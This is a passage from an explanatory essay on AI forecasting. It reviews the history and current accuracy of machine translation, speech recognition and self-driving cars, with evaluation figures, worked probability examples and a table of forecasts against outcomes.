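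The report only weakly supports Bar-Hillel, since the committee would have reached the same verdict if good machine translation had been possible but too expensive. Its comment on early demonstrations is more relevant here. The committee wrote that translations of simple or selected texts had been deceptively encouraging, while those of ordinary scientific texts were uniformly discouraging. The 1954 demonstration by IBM and Georgetown used texts of the simple or selected kind.

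### Translating by probability

In the late 1980s a group at IBM that included Peter Brown, Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer gave up writing rules and began estimating probabilities from existing translations. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in English and French.

Their noisy-channel model, which the group had already used for speech recognition, rests on a convenient fiction. It treats the sentence to be translated, f, as a garbled version of a sentence e in the other language, and translating means recovering e. By Bayes' rule:

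P(e given f) = P(e) × P(f given e) / P(f)

P(f) is the same for every candidate, so the program ignores it and chooses the e with the highest value of P(e) × P(f given e). The language model, P(e), measures how likely anyone is to write e, and needs only text in one language. The translation model, P(f given e), measures how well the two sentences correspond, and needs texts with their translations.

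Bar-Hillel's own sentence shows how this works. Suppose that f is "The box was in the pen" and the program is choosing between two French translations, with these invented probabilities:

| Candidate e | P(e) | P(f given e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| La boîte était dans le stylo (writing pen) | 1 in a billion | 0.30 | 0.30 in a billion |
| La boîte était dans le parc (playpen) | 20 in a billion | 0.02 | 0.40 in a billion |

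"Stylo" corresponds to "pen" much more often than "parc" does, so the translation model favours the writing pen. But "dans le parc" is far more common in French writing than "dans le stylo", and this difference outweighs that preference, so the program correctly picks the playpen.

The translation is correct for a bad reason, however. "Parc" is also the French for "park", and "dans le parc" is common mainly because people write about parks. The early language models calculated the probability of each word from only the one or two words before it, so the word "box" would not have affected the choice. Changing the sentence to "The ink was in the pen" changes P(e) by the same factor for both candidates, so "parc" remains 20 times as likely as "stylo" and the program wrongly chooses it again.

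The first results were modest. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown and colleagues tested the system on 73 French sentences with a restricted vocabulary and judged 48 per cent of the translations acceptable. The IBM team reported that by 1993 government evaluators found the system's English more fluent than that of Systran, the leading rule-based program, but less faithful to the original.

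When Moravec counted translation among AI's successes in 1998, the best-known free service was AltaVista's Babel Fish, which had opened months earlier. It ran on Systran's hand-written rules, which descended from work in the 1960s. So part of the apparent breakthrough was an old kind of program reaching a much larger public through the web.

The statistical approach took over in the following decade. In *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (2003), Philipp Koehn, Franz Josef Och and Daniel Marcu showed that programs did better if they stored translations of short runs of words as well as single ones. This helps with idioms and local word order. Phrases of up to three words gave most of the benefit. Google then used far more data than the IBM group had. By 2007 its engineers were training language models on up to two trillion words, and translations were still improving at the largest sizes.

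*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by the Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, attributes this success to the supply of examples rather than to translation being easy. People translate every day for practical reasons and leave behind enormous quantities of translated text that a program can learn from. This explanation makes the progress less useful to forecasters, because it gives no reason to expect the same in tasks that leave few records, such as running a small business or repairing a roof.

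### Neural translation and the claims of parity

From about 2014, researchers replaced the phrase tables with neural networks. A neural system writes its translation one word at a time, and the probability of each word depends on the whole source sentence and on everything written so far, so the system can at least take the ink into account when it translates "pen". It also represents words as lists of numbers, so what it learns about "box" can carry over to "crate".

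Google's Yonghui Wu and colleagues described the first large commercial neural translation system in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). Raters compared it with the company's older phrase-based system and with human translators on 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, scoring each translation from 0 to 6. From English into Spanish, the old system scored 4.89, the new one 5.43 and human translators 5.50. From Chinese into English, the scores were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64. Across six language directions, the new system closed between 58 and 87 per cent of the gap between the old system and human translators.

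Two years later Microsoft claimed to have matched human translators on Chinese news. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hany Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers rated translations of about 2,000 sentences from a standard news test, using a scale of 0 to 100. The best version of the system and a new professional translation both scored about 69.

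Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk (2018) re-examined the claim in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They used only articles originally published in Chinese and asked professional translators whether the human or the machine translation was better. The judges saw single sentences in half of the test and whole articles in the other half. When judging how well single sentences kept the original meaning, they preferred the machine 50 per cent of the time and the human 41 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. With whole articles, they preferred the human by 52 per cent to 37. They preferred the human translation for fluency in both cases.

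Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could translate the name of one phone feature several ways within a single article. The raters in both company tests saw only isolated sentences, so they couldn't notice these inconsistencies, which were the kind of error these systems were most likely to make.

### How good is machine translation now?

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main human evaluation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 language pairs. The organisers picked the news articles, social-media posts and speech transcripts they expected to be hardest. In most pairs, judges saw whole passages in context, marked the errors and gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. For 15 of the pairs, the judges also scored a translation by a professional agency.

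The human translation came first or joint first in six of these 15 pairs, and at least one machine beat it in the other nine. The table shows ten of the results. Scores cannot be compared across rows because each pair had its own judges.

| Translation | Human | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
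| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

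The human translations were a fairly easy standard to meet. Kocmi and colleagues point out that these translations may contain errors and that nobody had checked them as thoroughly as a sworn translation or a published novel.

The choice of judges may matter too. The human translation finished at the top in five of the six language pairs judged by professional translators or linguists with experience of such work, but in only one of the other nine, where the judges were mostly university annotators or selected crowd workers. The languages also differ between the two groups, so this doesn't prove that experts rate human translations more favourably. In Serbian, a researcher with translation experience re-marked 40 documents and still put Gemini clearly ahead of the human, although she found more idiomatic phrases in the human version.

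The most careful study of expert judges covers only translation from English into Russian. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) gave 13 professional linguists as much time as they wanted to judge translations from WMT's 2024 round. The linguists spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds for the original judges, and found about seven times as many errors. For accuracy, the best machine scored 83.7 and the human translation 80.8. For fluency, the best machine scored 84.1 and the human translation 87.1. With all errors combined, the study found no clear difference between the human translation and those of the top two machines. Most of the authors work for Yandex, whose own system was tested but ranked below the human and both of those machines.

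Some texts are still much harder than others. At WMT, transcribed speech got the lowest scores, probably because the speech recogniser had already made mistakes. The best system's score for Estonian was 71 on speech and 97 on fiction. Fiction did surprisingly well across most languages, but the English source was two chapters of a single amateur story, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty. Judges who count errors may also give high marks to a correct translation that has lost the author's voice. In specialised tests, systems still had trouble with technical terms, unusual spelling and grammatical gender. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that models are far behind human experts at following prescribed terminology in English–Turkish scientific texts.

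Machine translation systems fail badly in Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania with little text online, and often wrote Swahili instead. Gemini scored 9.8, but the human translation scored only 9.6 and the judges agreed very little with each other, so these scores can't reliably show whether machines match human translators.

General language models have mostly overtaken dedicated translation services. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose model, was the best or joint best machine in 14 of the 16 language pairs. In Icelandic it beat the best-placed commercial translation service by 26 points. But the dedicated systems are now usually language models as well. All but one of the outside teams used them, and most trained them further on translations. Algharb, the winner in Chinese, is a fairly small general model adapted in this way. Such systems can match the largest models in major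 languages but are less dependable in others. In Egyptian Arabic, Algharb scored 3 and GPT-4.1 scored 77. Many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the dialect, which probably explains Algharb's low score.

Developers have since replaced these models. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry for the 2026 round built entirely from two newer general models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model writes eight successive drafts, and Gemini then compares the drafts in pairs to pick a winner. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports automatic scores for the 2026 entries. Translations that a person had edited came first or second in every language pair where they appeared, while translations people wrote from scratch ranked in the middle. Bar-Hillel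 recommended roughly this division of labour between machine and human editor.

These rankings need human confirmation, and Kim, Park and Kim leave that to WMT's official evaluation. When Wu and colleagues checked other automatic methods against the 2025 human scores, the standard ones picked the best of eight translations about as often as chance would. Language models were better judges, but even the best model picked the top translation only 22 per cent of the time in Chinese and 37 per cent in Russian.

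### Was Bar-Hillel wrong?

Testing a modern system on his sentence would prove little, because textbooks have quoted it with the answer for sixty years. New sentences of the same kind make a better test. To translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" into French, a translator has to know whether "it" refers to the trophy, which is masculine in French, or the suitcase, which is feminine. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy.

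Denis Emelin and Rico Sennrich (2021) built a set of such sentences in German, French and Russian for *Wino-X*. Neural translation systems did very badly on them because they relied on biases towards particular words and could not pick out the detail that settled the meaning. Yet three years earlier, similar systems had come close to professional translators on news sentences. So Bar-Hillel was right that translating some sentences takes knowledge, but he overestimated how much ordinary translation takes. A program can translate most news articles quite well by relying on nearby words.

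General language models handle these sentences much better. OpenAI's 2023 technical report says GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande, an English test of the same type on which people score about 94. Such models apparently learn the rough sizes of trophies and suitcases from text. Bar-Hillel's claim about machines was therefore wrong, because he assumed that people would have to write such facts down one by one. The Russian study is also evidence against his claim, because his objection concerned accuracy, and the experts rated the best machines above the human on accuracy.

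This knowledge came too late to support the forecasts. During the 1990s and 2000s, machine translation improved without much of the knowledge that had made it look like a test of general intelligence. Forecasters in 2005 had good reason to expect cheaper and more readable translations, and some reason to favour learning from examples over hand-written rules, but little reason to treat either as progress towards a machine that could do most jobs.

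Translation research did lead towards more general systems, though not in a way the forecasters had described. Google researchers designed the Transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. Today's language models also developed from the component that IBM called P(e), which only estimated how likely a sentence was. Ordinary engineering on a narrow task thus produced much of the method behind general language models, as the optimists would have hoped. But nobody could have predicted this in 2005 from the quality of translated web pages.

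## What did fluent speech recognition show?

When Moravec counted speech recognition among AI's successes in 1998, programs that took dictation at normal speaking speed had been on sale for only about a year. Earlier recognisers required users to pause after every word, needed adjusting to each user's voice, and often had a vocabulary of only a few hundred words. Fluent recognition means that anyone can speak normally and use a large vocabulary.

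Pauses help because they show where each word begins and ends. In normal speech words run together, and each sound changes depending on the sounds around it. *Machine Recognition of Human Language*, a survey from the mid-1960s, reported that no machine could handle continuous speech and that none was likely to before 1970.

John Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on translation, argued in a 1969 letter, *Whither Speech Recognition?*, that speech recognisers would stay very limited unless they understood speech almost as well as a native speaker does. As with Bar-Hillel's claim about translation, if Pierce was right, fluent recognition would be strong evidence of progress towards human-level AI.

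### DARPA's programme and the Harpy system

In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme called Speech Understanding Research, against the advice of a committee that Pierce led. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the head of DARPA's computing office, Lawrence Roberts, wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers recommended 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year and planned a five-year follow-on programme.

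Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the goals. Reddy, who led the group, reports the results in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. Harpy answered requests to find documents, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. It misinterpreted 5 per cent of requests, against a goal of less than 10. It needed roughly 30 million instructions for each second of speech, about a tenth of what the planners had allowed, but a 1-MIPS machine still took half a minute to process each second.

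Harpy achieved this by restricting what people could say. Its designers compiled every permitted sentence into one network of sounds, and the program looked for the path through the network that best matched the recording. To save time, it followed only the most promising paths, a technique called beam search that recognisers used for decades. The 5 per cent figure also depended on sound patterns stored for each speaker. In a separate test on spoken digits, a shared set of patterns for 20 speakers raised the error rate from 2 to 7 per cent, and using a telephone raised it to as much as 11 per cent.

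A sister system, Hearsay-II, showed how much the restricted grammar helped. It misinterpreted 16 per cent of requests with the same simple grammar as Harpy and 26 per cent with a more complex one.

DARPA ended the programme in 1976 without funding the second five years. Nobody had settled the details of the final tests at the start, and some of the agency's managers thought the programme had failed. J.C.R. Licklider, a former head of the computing office, thought it had met its main objectives but had not produced a good enough demonstration. Reddy called it one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true "on time and within budget".

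Reddy had the better case on the written goals, which allowed a restricted grammar and a narrow task. But those goals were far easier than what Roberts had wanted, so meeting them was weak evidence of how soon a machine could follow ordinary speech.

### Sounds as hidden states

The method that later made dictation possible came from another Carnegie Mellon system, Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974. It used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of states that the program cannot observe directly. A state is roughly one part of a speech sound, such as the start of the "t" in "tea". A recogniser of this kind works in four steps:

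1. It measures the sound about a hundred times a second and turns each measurement into a list of numbers, such as the energy at different pitches.
2. For every state, it estimates how likely that state is to produce those numbers. It also has a probability for staying in the state and one for moving to the next.
3. It joins states into sounds, sounds into words and words into sentences. A language model, like the one in IBM's translation system, then scores each sequence of words.
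4. It searches for the sequence of words that best fits both the sound and the language model.

"Two" and "too" sound the same, so the first two steps cannot distinguish them. The language model can pick "two" before "tickets" without any understanding of what a ticket is, because "two tickets" is much more common than "too tickets".

The program learns its probabilities from recordings with transcripts, and nobody has to mark where each sound begins. Many experts doubted that this could work. Linguists pointed out that no human language follows such simple rules, and a study group in 1971 had recommended giving machines knowledge at six levels, up to the meaning of the sentence. Huang, Baker and Reddy recall in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014) that people expected the higher levels to require breakthroughs in AI. The probabilities were a good enough approximation at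 every level. One account quoted by the National Research Council describes Baker's system as "nothing but numbers", with no grammar and no knowledge base.

### Dictation reaches the shops

Baker and his wife Janet, who worked on the same approach, took it to IBM. A program there with a 1,000-word vocabulary needed about an hour of mainframe time to decode one sentence. The Bakers founded Dragon Systems in 1982. The company released a large-vocabulary dictation program in 1990, but users still had to pause between words. Late in 1993 the Bakers realised that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for continuous speech. Dragon NaturallySpeaking appeared in mid-1997 with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, and IBM released its rival ViaVoice in August. The two programs together sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year.

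This history supports Moravec's account of the stall better than most of his examples do. The central idea was already 23 years old. Huang and colleagues say that Dragon looked for simpler algorithms that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day, and that its success did not come from radically new ones.

However, the products were less fluent than they seemed. New users first had to read aloud so the program could adjust to their voices, and the programs worked best for one person speaking clearly into a nearby microphone. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, wrote that commercial recognisers had succeeded only in a few constrained uses. He described an experiment in which people held a spontaneous conversation and later read a transcript of it aloud. The recogniser got 52.6 per cent of the words wrong in the conversation and 28.8 per cent wrong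 in the reading, although the words were the same.

### The Switchboard record

Researchers measure accuracy by the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words spoken

Suppose someone says the ten-word sentence "I do not want to sell the house in June", and the program writes "I do want to sell a house in late June". The program has deleted "not", replaced "the" with "a" and inserted "late", which is three errors in ten words, or an error rate of 30 per cent. If its only error had been deleting "not", the error rate would be 10 per cent, but the transcript would still mean the opposite of what was said.

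The best-known test of conversational speech is Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers on a set topic. Early recognisers got about two-thirds of the words wrong. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives error rates of 43 per cent in 1995 and 19.3 per cent in 2000. The winning system in a 2004 evaluation still had an error rate of 15.2 per cent, and there was little visible progress for several years afterwards.

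Deep learning ended the slow period. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft replaced the part of the recogniser that matches sounds to states with a many-layered neural network. Trained on the same 309 hours of calls as the old version, the new one cut the error rate on the 2000 Switchboard test from 23.6 per cent to 16.1. Other groups soon reached 12 to 14 per cent with systems much simpler than the 2004 winner. IBM reached 8.0 per cent in 2015.

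### Two claims about human accuracy

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech recogniser had matched people. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared it with professional transcribers on Switchboard and on CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives. IBM disagreed after hiring its own transcribers. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) found that people did much better on CallHome than Microsoft had reported.

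| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three human transcribers | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's margin over human transcribers on Switchboard was about 21 words in a test of 21,400. The company had included the recordings in a transcription firm's weekly work without identifying them as a test, so its human error rate reflects ordinary working conditions. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it. For IBM's comparison, three people each listened three or four times, and a senior colleague checked their work. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) reports that IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment and that the company used the best person's score as the human standard.

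On Switchboard, the result depends on which transcriber the system is compared with. IBM's system made more errors than its best transcriber but fewer than its worst. In August 2017 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1 per cent, the same as IBM's best transcriber. On CallHome the choice of transcriber makes no difference, because even the least accurate of IBM's three was much more accurate than either company's system. Microsoft's transcribers had apparently left out many more words than IBM's.

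Switchboard results also overstated the machines' ability. Of the 40 test speakers, 36 also appeared in the training recordings, and Saon and colleagues wrote that their networks were very good at memorising speech patterns. They called parity with humans on CallHome "a distant dream". The 2016 claim of human-level transcription was therefore fair for polite calls between strangers, judged against routine commercial transcription, but premature for conversation in general.

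By then the test itself was limiting how well systems could score. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) reports that correcting mistakes in the official transcripts and changing the scoring rules lowered the best research system's error rate to 2.3 per cent.

### What would a forecaster have predicted?

Switchboard is a good test of forecasting by trend because few AI tasks have such a long numerical record. Suppose a forecaster takes two past results, assumes the error rate will keep falling by the same percentage each year, and calculates when it will reach 5.5 per cent, the level IBM reached in 2017.

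| Date of forecast | Results used | Fall per year | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 | 15% | 2008 |
| 2008 | 19.3% in 2000, 15.2% in 2004 | 6% | 2021 |
| 2013 | 19.3% in 2000, 12.6% in 2013 | 3% | 2038 |

The first forecast was nine years too early. The last, made in 2013, used the most data but was the least accurate, at 21 years too late, because deep learning had only begun to affect the results. A forecast based only on deep-learning systems, whose error rate fell from 16.1 per cent in 2011 to 12.6 per cent in 2013, would have given about 2020. But in 2013 nobody could be sure that two years of results from a new method were a better guide than the previous decade.

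The 2008 forecast has another weakness, because the 2004 result came from a different set of calls. IBM later ran one of its 2017 networks on both sets and got error rates of 7.2 per cent on the older calls and 10.1 per cent on the newer ones. If the same ratio held in 2004, the winning system would have had an error rate of about 11 per cent on the older set. The forecast would then move from 2021 to about 2009. Progress in the early 2000s would not have been slow, and the real standstill would have come after 2004.

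Specialists' forecasts were no better. In 2015 Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past trends and expected human accuracy "within the next decade", probably with several orders of magnitude more training data. Two years later IBM was close to it, using better networks and the same 1,975 hours of recorded calls. In 2014 Huang and colleagues had predicted that the field would pass the Turing test within 40 years, with human accuracy in everyday situations as the ultimate goal. Reddy had been too optimistic in 1976, when he predicted a $20,000 system for connected speech within ten years.

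Forecasters of human-level AI had no comparable record, and even with one, an honest extrapolation could have been wrong by decades.

### How good is speech recognition now?

Accuracy still depends heavily on who is speaking and where. In mid-2025 Nvidia's Canary-Qwen led the public ranking of English speech recognisers kept by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It got 1.6 per cent of words wrong in clearly read audiobooks and about 10 per cent in recorded meetings, even though everyone in the meetings wore a microphone.

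Distant microphones and overlapping voices make speech recognition harder. In a 2024 contest called NOTSOFAR-1, systems had to transcribe office meetings and work out who was speaking. A leading team from the University of Science and Technology of China reported an error rate of about 23 per cent on development recordings with one microphone, and 14 per cent with several.

Accents and dialects cause errors too. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five large companies' recognisers in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). The average error rate was 35 per cent for Black American speakers and 19 per cent for white ones. Those systems are now old, but the study shows that a single average can hide large differences between groups of speakers.

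Speech recognition has quickly expanded to more languages. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, which handles more than 1,600 languages, and reported that it got fewer than 10 per cent of characters wrong in 78 per cent of them. A system can come close to that limit and still get many words wrong. If one character in ten is wrong and the mistakes are spread evenly, about 41 per cent of five-letter words contain a mistake. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true share is probably lower.

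Newer recognisers can also invent text. OpenAI's Whisper writes its transcript word by word, much as a language model does, and can keep producing text when nobody is talking. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran it on about 13,000 clips and found that roughly 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often in clips with long pauses. Such inventions barely change the average word error rate, but a single one in a medical record could do more harm than many misspelt names.

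Following a live conversation takes more than transcribing it. The data company Scale AI tested this in *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), using spoken conversations in which people hesitate, correct themselves mid-sentence and refer back to earlier remarks. The best model, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, passed about 55 per cent of the tests. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that a system can recognise most of the words and still lose track of what the speaker wants.

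### Does transcription require understanding?

People can transcribe meaningless speech. Lippmann describes a test in which listeners heard sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive" and got only 2 per cent of the randomly chosen words wrong. The best recogniser of the early 1990s made 3.6 per cent errors on sensible sentences when it could use a simple grammar, but 17 per cent without one. So the machine depended more than people did on predicting the next word. Lippmann concluded that researchers should work on recognising the sounds themselves, which deep learning later greatly improved.

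The errors that remained in 2016 also suggest that the machines did not follow the conversation. Xiong and colleagues found that their system and the human transcribers made much the same mistakes, except with words such as "uh-huh" and "um". *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), a follow-up by the same company, suggests that people rarely confuse the two because a listener says "uh-huh" to let the other person continue, while a speaker says "um" to keep talking.

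Pierce was therefore wrong about what recognition requires. His mistake also weakens the optimists' argument, because a machine that can match professional transcribers without understanding much of what people mean is not necessarily close to doing other mental work. On Nilsson's employment test, good transcription covers most of a typist's job but only the first step of a receptionist's job, which also involves working out what the caller needs and acting on it.

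Engineers used conventional methods, faster computers and recorded examples to solve most of a problem that a respected critic had tied to human-like understanding. This supports a narrower claim, that a forecaster in 2005 could reasonably have expected the same approach to work on other tasks with plenty of recordings and a clear right answer. But the best telephone transcripts of the time still had roughly one word in seven wrong, so fluent recognition of ordinary conversation was predicted but not yet achieved.

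## What did self-driving vehicles show?

In 1995, a minivan steered itself most of the way across the United States, while the best speech recognisers got 43 per cent of the words in a telephone call wrong. Driving therefore looked like one of the argument's best examples, and Moravec cited such trips in 1998. But driverless taxis did not open to the public until 2020, and in late 2026 most Americans still live outside the areas they serve.

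### The demonstrations

Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, led the early European work. In the comments on *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls hearing Dickmanns announce the first results at a conference in 1987. A van had driven itself at 90 kilometres an hour on the autobahn outside Munich, with no other traffic on the road. The on-board computers were too slow to analyse a whole video image, so the program analysed only small patches where it predicted the lane edges would be.

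In 1995 Dickmanns's team took a Mercedes from Germany to Denmark. The journalist Dave Roos reports that the drive covered more than 1,050 miles and reached a top speed of 111 miles an hour. The computer controlled the steering, accelerator and brakes, and it could overtake other vehicles. But the safety driver had to step in about every nine kilometres, or nearly 190 times over that distance.

That July, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University set out from Pittsburgh for San Diego in a Pontiac minivan called Navlab 5. The van steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2015). It averaged more than 60 miles an hour, according to The Star (2017). A program called RALPH found the road in video images and worked out how far to turn the wheel. But the researchers controlled the throttle and brake, according to Carnegie Mellon University's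 *Navlab 5* page, so they had to keep the van from hitting the car in front.

DARPA then held three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 it invited fifteen finalists to cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best got stuck after less than eight. In October 2005, five vehicles finished the 132-mile course that Moravec mentioned, and Stanford's entry won in just under seven hours. DARPA had given each team the route two hours before the start, as a long list of GPS positions. The 2007 race took place on the streets of a disused air base, where six of the eleven finalists completed about 60 miles in traffic made up of other entrants and cars with human drivers. The vehicles had to follow the rules of the road at junctions, but they met no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

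Google hired several of the leading engineers from these races and began its own project in 2009. In October 2010 it revealed that seven test cars had driven more than 140,000 miles on public roads in California with occasional human control, but only 1,000 miles without any. A trained driver always sat behind the wheel.

### How a self-driving car works

A typical modern system repeats four steps many times a second. Suppose a car is coming up behind a cyclist, who is nearing a parked van.

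1. **Sensing.** Cameras record colours and shapes, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures speeds. Software combines the readings and labels the cyclist and the van, with a position and a speed for each.
2. **Locating.** GPS can be wrong by several metres, which is more than the width of a lane. The program compares the sensor readings with a detailed map of lanes and kerbs that the company made beforehand, and works out the car's position to within centimetres.
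3. **Predicting.** The program estimates what everyone nearby might do in the next few seconds. It might give an 80 per cent chance that the cyclist will swing out round the van and a 20 per cent chance that she will stop.
4. **Planning.** The program compares many possible paths and speeds, rejects any that could cause a collision or break a traffic rule, and picks the best of the rest. Here it would slow down and leave the cyclist room.

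At first engineers wrote most driving software by hand. Early exceptions included ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer from a person's driving, which Carnegie Mellon tested on roads in 1989. In the 2010s engineers switched to deep learning for labelling objects, because nobody can write rules for every way a pedestrian might look. They then used networks trained on recorded traffic for much of the prediction. Planning changed last. In 2024 Tesla released driver-assistance software and said that a network trained on video of human driving had replaced more than 300,000 lines of its hand-written code.

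The cars in service today therefore share very little with Navlab 5. Its trip was good evidence that a computer could follow a lane, but the rest of driving needed laser sensors, detailed maps and learning methods that did not yet exist or work well enough.

### What 98 per cent leaves out

Navlab 5's 98 per cent still left it far from being a product. If the car had a 98 per cent chance of getting through any given mile without help, its chance of getting through n miles would be 0.98 to the power n.

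| Length of trip | Chance of needing no help |
|---|---|
| 10 miles | 82% |
| 100 miles | 13% |
| 2,850 miles | about 1 in 10^25 |

To have a 99 per cent chance of completing the trip to San Diego with nobody at the wheel, the car would have to average about 284,000 miles between the times it needed help. That is nearly 5,700 times as far as 50 miles.

This calculation treats every mile as equally hard, but problems are concentrated in towns and at roadworks. The cars did better on easier roads, and *AVCS Research at Carnegie Mellon University* reports drives of over 90 miles on public roads without human intervention. Researchers can choose an easy route for a demonstration, but a taxi company's customers mostly want to go into town. Brooks made a similar point when a reader offered him a ride in a Tesla, replying that "average case performance does not include edge case performance".

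A single trip also shows almost nothing about safety. Waymo, the company that Google's project became, quotes national figures that imply American drivers average about one police-reported crash every 300,000 miles. At that rate, a driver could make the trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego about a hundred times between crashes, and even a driver ten times worse would probably complete a single trip without one.

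### How many miles would prove a fleet safe?

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American policy research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers had a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet is exactly as dangerous as that, its chance of driving n miles without a death is about:

e^(−1.09 × n / 100,000,000)

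After ten million miles this chance is still 90 per cent, so a clean record over that distance proves nothing. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, its owner needs a distance at which such a record would happen by luck only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives:

n = 3.0 × 100,000,000 / 1.09 = about 275 million miles

*Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes RAND's illustration that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance. Brian Smith of NASA posted it to a system safety mailing list four days after an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a woman in Arizona.

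One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Proving that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes even more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure for a 20 per cent improvement as 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer fleet about 44, a difference barely large enough to rule out luck. The same paper objects that RAND's statistical method is inaccurate when deaths are few. The website Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes would raise the requirement for a test without deaths from 275 million miles to about 300 million.

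None of these corrections would have helped developers in 2016. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can demonstrate its safety on injuries in fewer miles. Even so, at RAND's rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, it would have to drive just under 4 million miles without one. Fortune (2016) reported Paddock's estimate that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

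Driverless cars took so long partly because the AI was hard to build and partly because safety takes a long time to prove. Even a perfect car finished in 2016 would have needed years on the road before anyone could show how safe it was.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Developers gave dates anyway. The table includes some of the best-known forecasts, as well as predictions Brooks made in response to the general optimism.

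| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020 |
| 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Teslas will have "complete autonomy" by 2017 | Owners still had to supervise them |
| 2017 | Musk | People will be able to sleep in their Teslas in about two years | They could not do so safely |
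| 2018 | Brooks | No driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and destination in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |
| 2018 | Brooks | No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Waymo was in 15 US cities by autumn 2026 |
| 2019 | Chris Urmson, Aurora | Tens of thousands of self-driving vehicles on the road within five years | Waymo had about 1,500 in May 2025 |
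| 2019 | Musk | A million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None |

Brooks responded to the forecast of a million robotaxis by predicting that on 31 December 2020 no Teslas would be carrying paying members of the public on ordinary streets without a safety driver. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, an AI enthusiast, also doubted the forecast and offered to eat the million taxis if they appeared.

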